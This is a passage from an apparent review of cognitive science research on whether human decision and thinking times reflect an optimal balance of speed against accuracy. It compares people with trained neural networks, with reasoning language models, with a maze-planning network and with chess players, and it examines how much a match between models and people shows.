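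*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*m*)

The significance level reported for the correlation of 0.159 implies roughly 1,500 observations. Dividing them into 19 equal groups would put about 79 in each, and a correlation of only 0.15 across individual observations would rise to 0.80 across the group averages. This is a rough estimate because the actual groups were probably unequal, but it shows that a weak relationship can produce such a high figure. The same grouping would raise the 0.30 that Butkus and colleagues found across 10,000 photographs to about 0.99.

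| Study | Each data point is | Data points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butkus and colleagues | A photograph | 10,000 | 0.30 |
| Cheng and colleagues, time penalty | A picture | 1,320 | 0.40 |
| Bonnen and colleagues | A group of trials | 19 | 0.80 |

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) fitted a separate network to the choices and reaction times of each of 75 people, who had to report which way a bird was pointing while ignoring the birds around it. Across the 75 people, the networks' mean reaction times had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the people they were fitted to, so fitting can reproduce how fast each person is on average. But the networks got the timing of errors wrong. When the surrounding birds pointed another way, people's fastest responses tended to be less accurate, while the networks showed the opposite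 trend.

### Reasoning models

Large reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of steps before answering. Their developers train them with rewards for correct answers, which need not penalize long chains. The length of the chain, counted in tokens (words or parts of words), can stand in for time.

De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, that this length predicts human reaction times. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlations for DeepSeek-R1 on seven kinds of reasoning task. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across the task averages. The 0.97 is based on only seven data points, so the 0.57 is more informative.

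Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with two versions of another model, GPT-OSS, on six of the tasks. Correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. On arithmetic, the models wrote more for harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons, such as additions of three numbers instead of two. People took longer over sums that required carrying when the problem was in digits, but not reliably when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. A general tendency to write at length would not easily produce this pattern.

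Critics have pointed out that these models also write long chains of reasoning for trivial problems such as 2 + 2, and that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. De Varda and colleagues replied that they are comparing how people and models allocate effort, not claiming that both use the same steps.

Later results depend on the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested whether people and models spend longer on the same problems when they have to find the best explanation. People took more time on longer problems (correlation 0.67), so reading time could have explained part of any match. After the researchers controlled for length, the match was still highly significant for the larger GPT-OSS model.

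*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between models and people on 50 made-up words. Only o4-mini wrote more about the words that took people longer.

This pattern most likely arises because the same problems are hard for both people and models. An arithmetic problem with more steps is harder for anyone, whether or not they are trying to save time. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of questions that combine several mental abilities, found that essentially every model produced longer reasoning on harder questions. But how hard a made-up word is for people may depend on its letters and sounds, which may affect a language model much less.

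But models don't necessarily match human times just because the same problems are hard for both. Hu and Wang describe an earlier study in which researchers trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The small models still wrote long chains of reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. A model apparently has to learn which problems need more work, and it can learn this from rewards for correct answers, without an explicit time penalty.

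### Accuracy at a fixed deadline

If extra time improves accuracy at different rates for people and a network, the same time penalty will make them stop at different times. Researchers can compare the rates directly by fixing when each must answer.

In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, Ajay Subramanian, Denis Pelli and colleagues asked 148 participants to sort photographs into 16 categories, answering at a beep. The beep came at one of five times, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared. Some pictures were blurred or noisy. The researchers matched the five beep times to five stages of processing in each network.

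People's accuracy rose gradually with time, at almost the same rate however blurred or noisy the pictures were. None of the networks reproduced this. The best ones matched people on clear pictures, but on the most degraded pictures their highest accuracy fell to as little as 20% of what people achieved on untimed trials. People never fell below 40% at the longest deadlines.

The recurrent network designed by Spoerer and colleagues was among the worst, and two versions of CNet were the best. But in an earlier comparison of reaction times for digits, Rafiei and colleagues found that CNet did worst and the recurrent network came second to RTNet. A network can therefore match how people improve with time without matching which pictures take them longer, or the reverse.

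The two CNets were also the only networks whose training tolerated more errors in early answers than in late ones. One of them lacked the parallel processing that gives CNet its gradual build-up, yet it did about as well as the other, which suggests that the training objective mattered more than the parallel processing. The weight given to accuracy at different times during training may therefore affect the match, even without a penalty for each step. The networks also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

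An earlier study by the same group shows how easily such curves can be made to agree. Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time*, found very similar curves for people and a version of MSDNet. But they gave the network far noisier pictures than people saw, and lined up the two time scales by eye. The detailed comparison used a single person, the only one of five who knew the purpose of the experiment. In the larger benchmark, where people and networks saw the same pictures, MSDNet was one of the worst matches.

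### Tests that would isolate the time cost

To test whether the match depends on the time penalty, one could keep the same network and replace its learned stopping rule with a confidence threshold that gives the same average number of steps. If the correlation stayed the same, the time penalty would have added nothing to it. This would be a fairer test than setting λ to zero, because without a time penalty, little in training pushes the network to stop early, as Graves found. If it used every step on every picture, there would be no variation to compare with people's reaction times.

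The closest thing to this test is Cheng and colleagues' comparison of their time penalty with the uncertainty measure on pictures of objects. The difference (0.40 against 0.36) was not statistically reliable. Butkus and colleagues' network would suit the test well because it spreads its answer over five steps even without a penalty, but they compared it with people only at values of λ from 0.1 to 1.

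Several studies have held difficulty constant. Butkus and colleagues' correlation then fell only to 0.26, while Bonnen and colleagues' fell to 0.159. This control tests whether a match goes beyond a particular measure of difficulty, but it can't show that a penalty on time produces the match, because a confidence threshold and a penalty on time both predict longer times on harder items.

The two approaches differ on items that are equally hard at first but benefit differently from extra time. Suppose people recognise two pictures 60% of the time after a brief look. With a longer look, accuracy rises to 90% for one picture and stays at 60% for the other. A network that waits until it is 80% sure will keep working on the second picture until it runs out of steps. A network that has learned to save time should stop early on that picture, if it can predict that waiting won't help.

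None of these studies sorted pictures this way. The deadline benchmark can't supply the necessary curves for single pictures, because each picture appeared at only one deadline. In the random-dot experiment by Balci and colleagues, people kept looking even when no dots moved together. This hints at a confidence threshold, which would explain the behavior better than a well-chosen penalty on time, unless people believed there was something to see.

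The most direct test is to change how much people lose by taking longer to answer. Researchers could choose λ to match people's average speed with short waits between trials, then calculate how much λ should fall when the waits get longer. The network would then have to predict how much people slow down on each picture, without further adjustment. Bogacz and colleagues ran the human part of this experiment with dots and asterisks, but none of the network studies has included both the human experiment and the network's predictions.

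Rafiei and colleagues partly tested this by comparing RTNet with people under speed and accuracy instructions. However, they used human accuracy to set the change in RTNet's threshold, so the network didn't predict how much more cautious people would become. Hu and Wang varied a setting meant to control GPT-OSS's reasoning effort. The correlations with human times hardly changed, but the length of the reasoning hardly changed either, especially in arithmetic. Neither study therefore made a real change to the value of time for the model.

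All of these tests need a noise ceiling. Spoerer and colleagues found that every network they tested fell significantly short of the ceiling, and RTNet also left room for improvement. The ceiling is unknown for the pictures that Cheng and colleagues used. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 64% of the variation that any model could explain if the ceiling is 0.5, but only 20% if it is 0.9. In the second case, a better stopping rule or vision network could still improve the match a great deal.

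## Does the account extend to preferences and planning?

Outside perception, people mostly take longer in the same situations where a model that balances time against reward takes longer. They plan longer when a goal is further away, and think longer about chess positions in which a deeper search finds a better move. But such models are worse at predicting how much time people spend, and people can spend too long on choices that hardly matter.

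Moving dots have a true direction, and in most experiments every wrong answer loses the same amount. When people choose between snacks, no outside fact makes one correct, and picking the worse of two similar snacks loses almost nothing. The best stopping rule has to account for these varying stakes.

### The value of computation

The value of computation measures whether more thinking is worthwhile. The idea comes from artificial intelligence research on how a program should use limited computing time. It is the expected gain in the quality of the choice minus the cost of the time:

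value of computation = expected value of the choice after thinking − expected value of the best choice now − cost of thinking

Suppose a diner knows that the soup is worth 5 points to them. The curry is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0, so its average is 4, and the diner would order the soup if they had to choose now. Reading the menu would reveal the curry's true value. Half the time the diner would switch to a curry worth 8, and otherwise they would keep the soup, so reading raises the expected value of the meal from 5 to 6.5. If reading takes time worth 0.5 points, the value of computation is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the diner should read.

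Now suppose the curry is worth either 5.4 or 4.4. Its average, 4.9, is much closer to the soup's value, so the choice seems harder. But reading the menu would raise the expected value only from 5 to 5.2, so the value of computation is −0.3 and the diner should order the soup immediately.

*Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) gives a general definition of the value of a computation when thinking takes several steps. This value includes the benefits and drawbacks of all later steps, assuming that the decision-maker chooses those well too. The best policy is to do whichever computation has the highest value, and to stop when none has a positive value. This is the same comparison between answering and waiting as in dynamic programming, except that the decision-maker also chooses what to think about.

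### Why close choices deserve less time

The diffusion model shows how much the stakes matter. Suppose the drift rate equals the difference in value between two items, and the noise and the threshold are both 1. The earlier formulas then give these results:

| | Clear difference (drift rate 2) | Close pair (drift rate 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean decision time | 0.48 s | 0.99 s |
| Better item chosen | 98% | 60% |
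| Gain over guessing, per second, if a correct answer earns one point | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gain over guessing, per second, if the person keeps the chosen item | 2.0 | 0.02 |

When people judge dots, evidence that is ten times weaker makes each second of deliberation a tenth as useful. When they choose between goods, it makes each second a hundredth as useful, because the difference in value between the goods is also ten times smaller. Yet with a fixed threshold, people would spend twice as long on the pair that is closer in value.

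Satohiro Tajima and colleagues derived the best policy for choosing between two items of uncertain value in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*. At each moment, the decision-maker has an estimate of each item's value and can take either item or spend more time gathering evidence. Adding five points to both estimates adds five points to the expected value of each of the three options, so it can't change which one is best. The policy therefore depends only on the difference between the two estimates, and a diffusion model that tracks this difference can implement it. The difference required to make a choice falls over time because each new piece of evidence changes the estimates less.

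When a person makes a series of choices in a fixed total time, the quality of the items still matters. If the items are good on average, each second of deliberation delays another good item, so the threshold should fall faster. But the person should not decide faster on one unusually good pair, because they can't know at the start that it is unusual.

These results hold only if the person's satisfaction rises in proportion to an item's value. If satisfaction levels off, adding five points to both items no longer adds the same amount to every option, and tracking only the difference stops being optimal. Tajima and colleagues argue that the diffusion model may still come close to optimal in experiments with moderately valued food.

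### Why quick choices tend to be better

The original diffusion model suits someone who knows how far apart two options are but not which one is better. That is a strange assumption for a choice between snacks. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, analyse a person who is uncertain about both the size of the difference and which option is better, and who loses a fixed amount of value for each second spent deciding.

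Suppose the items' values have a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence about each item has noise of 1. If the evidence for one item leads by *Z* after *t* seconds, the person's best estimate of the difference in value is *Z*/(*t* + 1). A lead of 2 gives an estimated difference of 1 after one second but only 0.2 after nine seconds, so the person has less reason to continue at that point.

The best threshold on this lead falls towards zero, and eventually it roughly halves each time the elapsed time doubles. Late choices are therefore wrong more often, as in the random-dot task. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that if the threshold rose, late choices would be right more often.

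When people decide for themselves when to stop, their quick choices tend to be better because they stop early when the evidence is clear. But when an experimenter interrupts them at a random moment, a later interruption gives them more evidence and a better choice. The link between speed and quality therefore doesn't mean that hurrying people improves their choices.

Preferences have no correct answer, so researchers can test the prediction by treating the item that people choose more often as the better one. Fudenberg and colleagues did this with snack choices that Krajbich, Armel and Rangel had collected. Each pair of snacks appeared only once, so they grouped similar pairs by people's ratings. On average, people were faster when they chose the more popular option, as the model with an uncertain difference predicts. The original diffusion model predicts equal times for both options.

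The same paper strengthens the earlier objection to inferring a time cost from behaviour. If the time cost can change freely during a decision, every stopping rule is optimal for some time cost.

### Are people faster when both options are good?

If the penalty for each second spent deciding is constant, choosing between two excellent snacks should take as long as choosing between two mediocre ones, provided the difference in value is the same. Some researchers expect people to choose faster between the excellent pair. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* describes the reasoning as a trade-off between speed and value, in which a person facing two similar options can avoid deadlock by giving up a negligible amount of accuracy. It reports that there is experimental evidence for this trade-off.

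Discounting future rewards, as some of the trained agents did, can explain why choices between better options are faster, because a one-second delay then loses ten times as much value for an item worth 10 points as for an item worth 1 point. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* notes that such discounting can make these faster choices optimal. With a constant penalty per second and three options, it finds that overall value should have only a weak effect on reaction times.

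*Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure* takes the same approach, using the effect of reward size on reaction times to infer how people value time. This is a reasonable way to measure that value, but, as with λ, matching the same reaction times can't then count as a successful prediction.

Callaway and colleagues found no strong evidence for the effect in two sets of snack choices, although they report that it is robust in several others.

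### Where people look before choosing

Eye movements provide a more detailed test because they show which option a person is considering at each moment. Callaway and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices among those they liked. Some people chose between two snacks at a time and others among three, while a camera recorded where they looked.

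The model starts with a rough belief about the value of every snack. It learns only about the snack it is looking at, by taking a noisy sample of that snack's value every 100 milliseconds. Each sample reduces the model's total reward, and so does each switch to another snack. The researchers approximated the policy that earns the highest total reward, because an exact solution was impractical for three items.

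The best policy favours sampling snacks whose value is uncertain and, when there are three, concentrates on the two that currently seem best. A sample is useful only if it could change the choice, usually by lowering the estimate for the leading snack or raising the estimate for the runner-up. The third snack is worth sampling again only if its value is much more uncertain.

People's eye movements followed several of these predictions. With three snacks, people became less likely to look at the worst one as the trial went on. After looking at two snacks, they were more likely to return to the first, instead of looking at the third, if they had rated the first one highly. They also looked at each snack for longer when there were two than when there were three. In the model, this happens because spreading samples over fewer items makes each estimate more certain, so changing it takes more evidence.

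The model does not predict from scratch how long people should take, because the researchers fitted five parameters to people's choices and eye movements: the noise in each sample, the penalty for taking a sample, the penalty for switching, a bias in the initial beliefs, and the randomness of the model's decisions about where to look. The fitted time penalty was about 4% of a standard deviation in snack value per second.

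Callaway and colleagues fitted the model using only even-numbered trials, then tested it against people's behavior on the odd-numbered ones. They also used the same five parameter values for the two-snack and three-snack tasks, so the fitted parameters alone cannot explain the differences between those tasks.

The model was less accurate about total looking time. It predicted too much time for hard choices among three snacks and too little skew in the distributions of looking times for both tasks. With two snacks, it too often chose after looking at only one of them. People seem to want to look at both options at least once, even when a second look is not worthwhile under the model.

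The model also assumes that people look at a snack in order to evaluate it. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* raises the possibility that some looking happens after the decision, in which case part of the looking time would not be deliberation.

### Too long on choices that hardly matter

An earlier study, *The allocation of time in decision-making* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2009), seemed to show that people allocate their time well. Participants made 27 choices between rewards available at different times. A model of optimal time allocation explained 54% of the variation in average decision time across these choices. People took less time when one option was much better than the other, as the model predicted.

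But a fixed threshold also makes people slower on close choices, as in the example above, so this pattern is not enough to show that people allocate time well.

In 2016, Oud and colleagues tested this more directly and found that people spent too much time on choices between nearly equal options. Participants did not respond to incentives to save time for choices with more at stake. When the experimenters cut off decisions that were taking too long, people earned more. This is strong evidence against optimal stopping, because participants could have earned more on their own by deciding sooner.

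Tajima and colleagues suggest that participants may not have learned what to expect from the options. Someone who underestimates the average reward, for example, will also underestimate how much they lose by waiting. This could explain the slowness without assuming people are bad at balancing time against reward, but their policy was still poor for the task.

They also point out that many experiments on preferences fix the number of choices instead of the total time, which can make slow decisions rational, as in the random-dot task. This defence doesn't apply to the experiment by Oud and colleagues, in which faster choices left time to earn more.

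A 2025 study, *Pause before action*, also favours short deliberation. It argues that there is a best thinking time when mental effort grows as thinking continues, so making people wait briefly should help more than making them wait a long time. Its simulations and an experiment with people both supported the claim that the best thinking time is short. This is compatible with the findings of Oud and colleagues, since people may answer too quickly in some settings and too slowly in others.

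### Planning a route through a maze

Planning is a stricter test of the value of thinking because the person receives no new evidence while they think. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) compared 94 people with a recurrent network in a maze. The maze was a four-by-four grid with walls and a hidden goal, and leaving one side led to the opposite side.

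Each round lasted 20 seconds. Each time a player reached the goal, they jumped to a random location and had to find their way back. People earned a bonus that depended on how often they reached the goal, and time spent planning left less time for moving.

The network could either move or imagine a route. Each move took 400 milliseconds of the round, and each imagined route took 120 milliseconds, however many steps it contained. To imagine a route, the network chose up to eight moves, predicted where each would lead, and checked whether the route reached the goal. Its next move was then more likely to be the route's first step if the route reached the goal, and less likely if it did not.

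Imagining a route takes 120 milliseconds, or 30% of the time a move takes, so it is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average. The researchers trained the network to collect as much reward as possible, without specifying when it should plan or using human thinking times. During this training, any extra thinking reduced the time left to earn rewards, whereas the training of reasoning models need not penalise long answers.

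The researchers took the figure of 120 milliseconds from earlier research on the speed of mental simulation and didn't adjust it to match people's thinking times. They did choose the duration of a move so that the network could make about as many moves per round as people. The rules of the task then determined the penalty for time spent planning, without a free weight like λ.

The researchers also had people follow routes marked on the screen. These rounds required no planning, so they showed how long each person needed to see the maze and press a key. The researchers used these delays to estimate how much of the time before each move people spent thinking.

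People and the network both thought longer when the goal was further away and before the first move after a jump. The network's average thinking time was about 50 milliseconds shorter than people's. It also seemed to plan at useful moments, because it earned less when the researchers prevented it from planning or shuffled the times when it planned.

The match for individual moves was much weaker. The network's probability of planning had a correlation of 0.186 with human thinking time in the same situation. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly, at 0.272. After the researchers controlled for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070, which was still above chance.

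These figures come from single moves by individual people, so they are much noisier than the 0.40 that Cheng and colleagues obtained with average times for each picture. Even so, the comparison with distance shows that most of the agreement arises because longer routes take more planning. The network explains why planning longer routes is worthwhile, but it adds little to predicting any particular pause.

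Jensen and colleagues also examined recordings from rats in a similar maze and found no relation between distance and the time a rat spent at its last reward before setting off. They suggest that the rats could plan without losing time, because they had to eat and then wait before another reward became available. This explanation fits the theory, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

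### Thinking time in chess

Chess provides a much larger test, with players who have practised for years and a clock that penalises slow thinking. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games, across 11 time settings ranging from one minute per player for the whole game to half an hour or more.

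The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much thinking would help in each position. They compared its top move after looking one move ahead with its top move after searching to a depth of 15. They measured the benefit of computation as the difference in estimated probability of winning between the two moves. In one position where thinking was very valuable, the shallow search led to capturing a pawn with the queen, but the deeper search showed that this would allow a winning attack. When both searches produced the same move, the benefit was zero.

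In all 11 settings, players spent more time on positions with a higher benefit. In ten-minute games, average thinking time was about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players were modestly more sensitive to the benefit.

Within individual games, the correlation between time and benefit was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The averages are still very precise because the study covered hundreds of millions of moves. The study therefore firmly establishes the average pattern but doesn't predict single moves well.

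Players can't know exactly how much thinking will help before they do it, so the researchers also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similar and their true values are uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players took longer when the expected benefit was high, even if the deeper search would only have confirmed their first choice.

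Uncertain positions are also harder, so a confidence threshold alone would make players slower on them, as with the networks. To test whether players consider how using time lowers their chance of winning, Russek and colleagues measured how much that chance fell as a player's clock ran down. They did not use thinking times for this estimate.

The cost of a delay rose faster than its length and was higher when little time remained. One simple formula with these properties is

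cost = *a* × (time spent / time left)^*b*

where *a* is positive and *b* is greater than 1. If *b* is 2, a computation with four times the benefit justifies only twice as much thinking, and halving the time left halves the time worth spending. Players' average times showed a similar flattening as the benefit rose. They also took longer in games with more starting time or with more seconds added after each move, as the measured cost implied.

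Russek and colleagues note that Hick's law could also produce the flattening if positions with a higher benefit offer more options. The effect of the time settings is better evidence that players respond to how valuable their time is. To predict average times, the researchers had to multiply Stockfish's search times by a freely chosen factor of 20,000, so the model explains the shape of the relationship better than the number of seconds.

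The model also wrongly predicted that players would move faster as their clocks ran down during a game. Players were slowest with an intermediate amount of time left, and faster with either a lot or very little. The researchers suggest that players may have prepared their early moves, which would make those moves faster than the model predicts.

Players also used different amounts of time in different settings when the time left, the state of the game and the benefit of thinking were the same, although the best policy would not change. Players may learn a typical pace for each kind of game instead of working out the value of time at every move, much as people seem to bring a habitual level of caution to perceptual tasks.

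### What the account predicts and misses

Outside perception, a model that balances time against reward predicts that quick choices tend to be better, that people look more at promising and uncertain options, and that they think longer when thinking could improve the result. In chess, it also predicts that people slow down when they have more time.

The account predicts less well when people will stop deliberating. They deliberate too long over close options, and chess players adjust too little to the time left on their clocks. People may deliberate too long over close options because they wait until they reach a fixed level of confidence, which could take longest when the options are close, even though being sure matters least there.

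## What does a match with human times show about human rationality?

If an optimised model is slow on the same decisions as a person, that is only weak evidence that the person optimises too, because RTNet and several other models also show this pattern although nobody trained them to save time. The evidence would be stronger if researchers set how heavily the model penalises time before seeing any human reaction times, and the model then predicted whole distributions of reaction times in new conditions. None of the network studies described so far has done this.

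### From a model's behaviour to people's goals

Written out in full, the argument from a match to human rationality has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers train a model only to avoid errors and save time.
2. Training brings the model close to the best stopping rule for that objective.
3. The model's reaction times resemble people's, although training used no human times.
4. A model with a different objective or mechanism would not have shown the same resemblance.
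5. Therefore people are also close to the best balance between errors and time.

Premise 1 is only roughly true of Cheng and colleagues' network, because its penalty also depends on confidence. Few studies have checked premise 2. Grahek and colleagues did, but they made no comparison with people. Premise 3 holds for only some features of human reaction times.

Premise 4 is the weakest. How strongly a match supports the conclusion depends on how much more likely the match is if people optimise than if they don't. This is the same likelihood ratio that Wald's test uses. Suppose an optimising model has a 90% chance of being slow on the same pictures as people, and a model that merely waits until it is confident has a 70% chance. A match would then raise the probability that people optimise from 50% to only 56%. If the chances were 50% and 5%, it would rise to 91%. A match that is harder to achieve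 can therefore be much better evidence, provided that models that don't optimise rarely achieve it.

Experiments have also tested directly whether people trade speed for accuracy in the way that earns them the most, and found that they are usually too cautious. A network that matches human times doesn't overturn this finding. If its overall speed is the same as people's, its time penalty is probably too low for the task.

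### Different mechanisms with the same reaction times

Even a perfect fit can provide little evidence about the mechanism if the model is flexible enough. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved this for the diffusion model and a related model in which evidence rises in a straight line. Both models let the rate of accumulation vary between trials, and if that variation can take any form, both can exactly match any pattern of choices and reaction times.

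For example, suppose someone gives 50 correct answers after 0.25 seconds, 30 correct answers after 0.5 seconds and 20 wrong answers after 0.4 seconds. If we ignore non-decision time, set the thresholds at +1 and −1 and remove the noise within trials, rates of 4, 2 and −2.5 per second on those 50, 30 and 20 trials reproduce the data perfectly. The same method works for any other set of answers and times.

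One way to restrict the model is to assume that telling people to hurry changes their threshold but not their rates. Halving the threshold in the example halves every decision time and leaves accuracy at 80%, so the restricted model would be wrong if hurrying caused more errors. Jones and Dzhafarov call the assumption theoretically questionable, and Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, cite six studies in which telling people to be fast lowered the estimated drift rate.

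*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) replied that nobody had proposed a model with such unlimited freedom, because it would be unfalsifiable. The diffusion models that researchers use assume a particular shape for the variation, usually a bell curve, and can fail to fit the data. This is a good defence of those models, although it means that some of their explanatory power comes from the choice of shape.

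Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, then imposed stricter limits. The rates could not depend on instructions, their distribution could have only one peak, and the noise within trials could not be negligible. In simulations based on real data, variation in the rates could still closely imitate variation in the starting point. A good fit alone therefore doesn't show that a varying starting point causes people's fast errors.

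Networks trained without human reaction times largely avoid this problem, because nobody chooses the distribution of their rates to fit people. Cheng and colleagues' penalised network is therefore more informative than their fitted one in one respect, since its shortage of very fast and very slow responses was a real finding about the time penalty.

But a different mechanism might have produced the same reaction times. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) studied the strategy of waiting for a single strong burst of motion and forgetting everything else. Wispinski and colleagues inferred that their agents without recurrence used this strategy. If each frame has a 5% chance of containing such a burst, the wait averages 20 frames. If stronger motion raises the chance to 20%, the wait averages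 five frames.

The strategy also produces realistic reaction-time distributions. The decision times alone have the wrong shape, since the shortest are the most common, but adding a variable non-decision time gives the familiar peak and long right tail. Stine and colleagues simulated both strategies and tried to identify which one had generated each data set. With 120 trials, 181 of 200 data sets gave no strong support to either strategy. With 12,000 trials, all but one strongly supported the correct one.

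A person who waits for bursts needs to see the motion more clearly to match someone who accumulates evidence. When the researchers fitted both models to six people, the burst model required four to seven times the sensitivity to motion. Reaction times and accuracy may therefore look the same for a person who sees the motion clearly but wastes most of the evidence and a person who sees it less clearly but uses all of it. This means a match with an optimal model can't show whether someone is making good use of their information.

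To tell the strategies apart, Stine and colleagues estimated each person's non-decision time from trials with completely clear motion, on which people had to answer as fast as they could without making mistakes. The averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.42 seconds. They also required each model to use the same sensitivity whether people chose when to answer or the experimenter cut the display short. The burst model failed at least one test for every person. The accumulation model did very well for three people but made some inaccurate predictions for the other three. Further analysis confirmed that five of the six accumulated evidence over a prolonged period.

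Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, found stronger evidence for accumulation by controlling every sample that an observer received. In one experiment, monkeys watched seven pulses of motion and then reported the overall direction. On the 3% to 5% of trials where the strongest pulse and the total pointed in opposite directions, both monkeys usually followed the total. Data from people and rats also favoured accumulation. The results support how accumulation models use evidence, but not any particular stopping rule, because the observers could not choose when to stop.

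A search experiment shows that whole distributions of response times can reveal differences between models that mean times do not. In *Distributional signatures of computation* (van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues, 2026), people looked for a small face made of black and white pixels among up to 320,000 random pixels. Mean search times rose roughly in a straight line with the size of the picture for people and for three quite different models, but the distributions of those times differed. The model that best matched people chose where to look at random and kept no record of where it had already looked. A model that always sampled the most promising location matched less well, although it made fuller use of its evidence.

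The models differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that people search without memory. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues also warn that different mechanisms can produce similar distributions. But the result does show that the model closest to people isn't always the one that uses information best.

### What "without human data" leaves open

Cheng and colleagues describe their penalised network as trained "without human data". This is accurate if it means that training used no human reaction times or choices from the experiments. Researchers still make many other decisions when they build such a model, and some of them can bring it closer to people:

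| Choice left to the researcher | Could it be tuned towards human times? | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the time penalty (λ) | Yes | Average speed and accuracy |
| Conversion of steps to seconds | Yes, unless something outside the model fixes it | Average speed and spread, but not relative shape |
| Non-decision time | Yes, unless measured separately | A shift in all reaction times |
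| Amount of noise | Yes | Accuracy, spread and the timing of errors |
| Architecture and length of training | Yes, by trying several and keeping the best | Which items are slow |
| Labels that people gave to pictures | Not directly, because they contain no times | Which pictures are hard |

What a match with human times shows depends partly on how the model's steps are converted to seconds. For Cheng and colleagues' random dots, the screen's frame rate fixed the conversion. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues fitted a separate conversion factor for each person, anywhere from a thousandth to 100,000. That is reasonable for their aim of comparing the shapes of distributions, but it means the models did not predict how many seconds people would take.

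Architecture is harder to classify. Cheng and colleagues used CORnet-S for the pictures partly because it predicted brain activity relatively well. They also chose how many steps to give it and how long to train the stopping module (20,000 passes for the dots and 10,000 for the pictures). None of these choices required human reaction times, but a researcher could have tried several versions and reported the one that matched people best.

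Choosing the network that best matches people can produce only a small correlation by chance across 1,320 pictures. If a researcher tried 100 networks whose stopping times were unrelated to human reaction times, the best would have a correlation of only about 0.07, so luck alone can't explain the 0.40 that Cheng and colleagues found.

People decided which training photographs to label as dogs or cars, so the network learned human categories. A picture that falls between two categories tends to be hard for both people and the network. The labels therefore help to explain why both are slow on the same pictures, even though they contain no information about time. With random dots, the experimenter's computer determines the right answer, so it is almost literally true that the network was trained without human data, provided that nobody used human results to choose λ.

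### Almost anything is optimal under some cost

Calling behaviour optimal explains little if the researcher can choose the penalty after seeing the behaviour. The simulations in *Pause before action*, for example, had a best moment to stop thinking only after the researchers added a penalty that rose with time.

A diffusion model that matches human times is no evidence that people optimise if λ, the weight on time relative to errors, was chosen to fit the data. Every threshold is the best one for some λ. Suppose, for example, that someone judges stimuli with a drift rate of 1 and noise of 1, takes 0.56 seconds to decide and gets 84% right. Their threshold is 0.83, which is the best one under Edwards's equation if λ is 0.24 errors per second.

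Suppose the same person then gets a block of harder stimuli, with a drift rate of 0.5, and knows how hard they are. If λ is still 0.24, the best policy is to decide in 0.26 seconds and get 63% right. Someone who keeps the old threshold out of habit will take 0.65 seconds and get 70% right. An experiment could easily distinguish the two. But if the researcher can choose a new λ for the harder block, setting it to 0.14 makes the old threshold optimal too, so the experiment can no longer show whether the person is following the best policy or a habit.

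A free λ is therefore acceptable if the same value has to work in several conditions. Chen's model of visual search met this requirement for some people but not for others. The problem also arises in research on memory. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* models memory as a trade-off between errors and the effort of storing items precisely, with λ as a free parameter. Its claim that precision depends on how likely people are to be asked about an item is easier to test, because experimenters can control that likelihood.

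*The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* calls the choice of cost function the critical point in theories that treat thinking as costly. A single cost function for all tasks would be easier to test but might reveal little about any one task. Using a separate function for each task can describe that task better but gives the researcher more freedom.

Costs can also be hard to distinguish from beliefs. When people predict the next item in a random sequence, recent items influence them too much. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* explains this by a cost on precise inference, but notes that people who believe the sequence keeps changing would also gradually discount older items in a similar way. Slow decisions are ambiguous in the same way, since people who keep watching a display with no clear motion may expect to see some.

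One solution is to set the value of time without using the reaction times the model has to explain, as Russek and colleagues did for chess and Jensen and colleagues did for the maze. Neither model predicted individual pauses very well, but with the value set this way, the researchers could not adjust it to remove the errors.

### Optimality as a method

The best-known defence of optimal models treats optimality as a way of finding good theories. Infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation, so Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, narrow the search by specifying the problem a person faces, the computations available and the resources those computations use. The researcher then derives the best mechanism within these limits and compares its predictions with data. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem or the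 limits and tries again.

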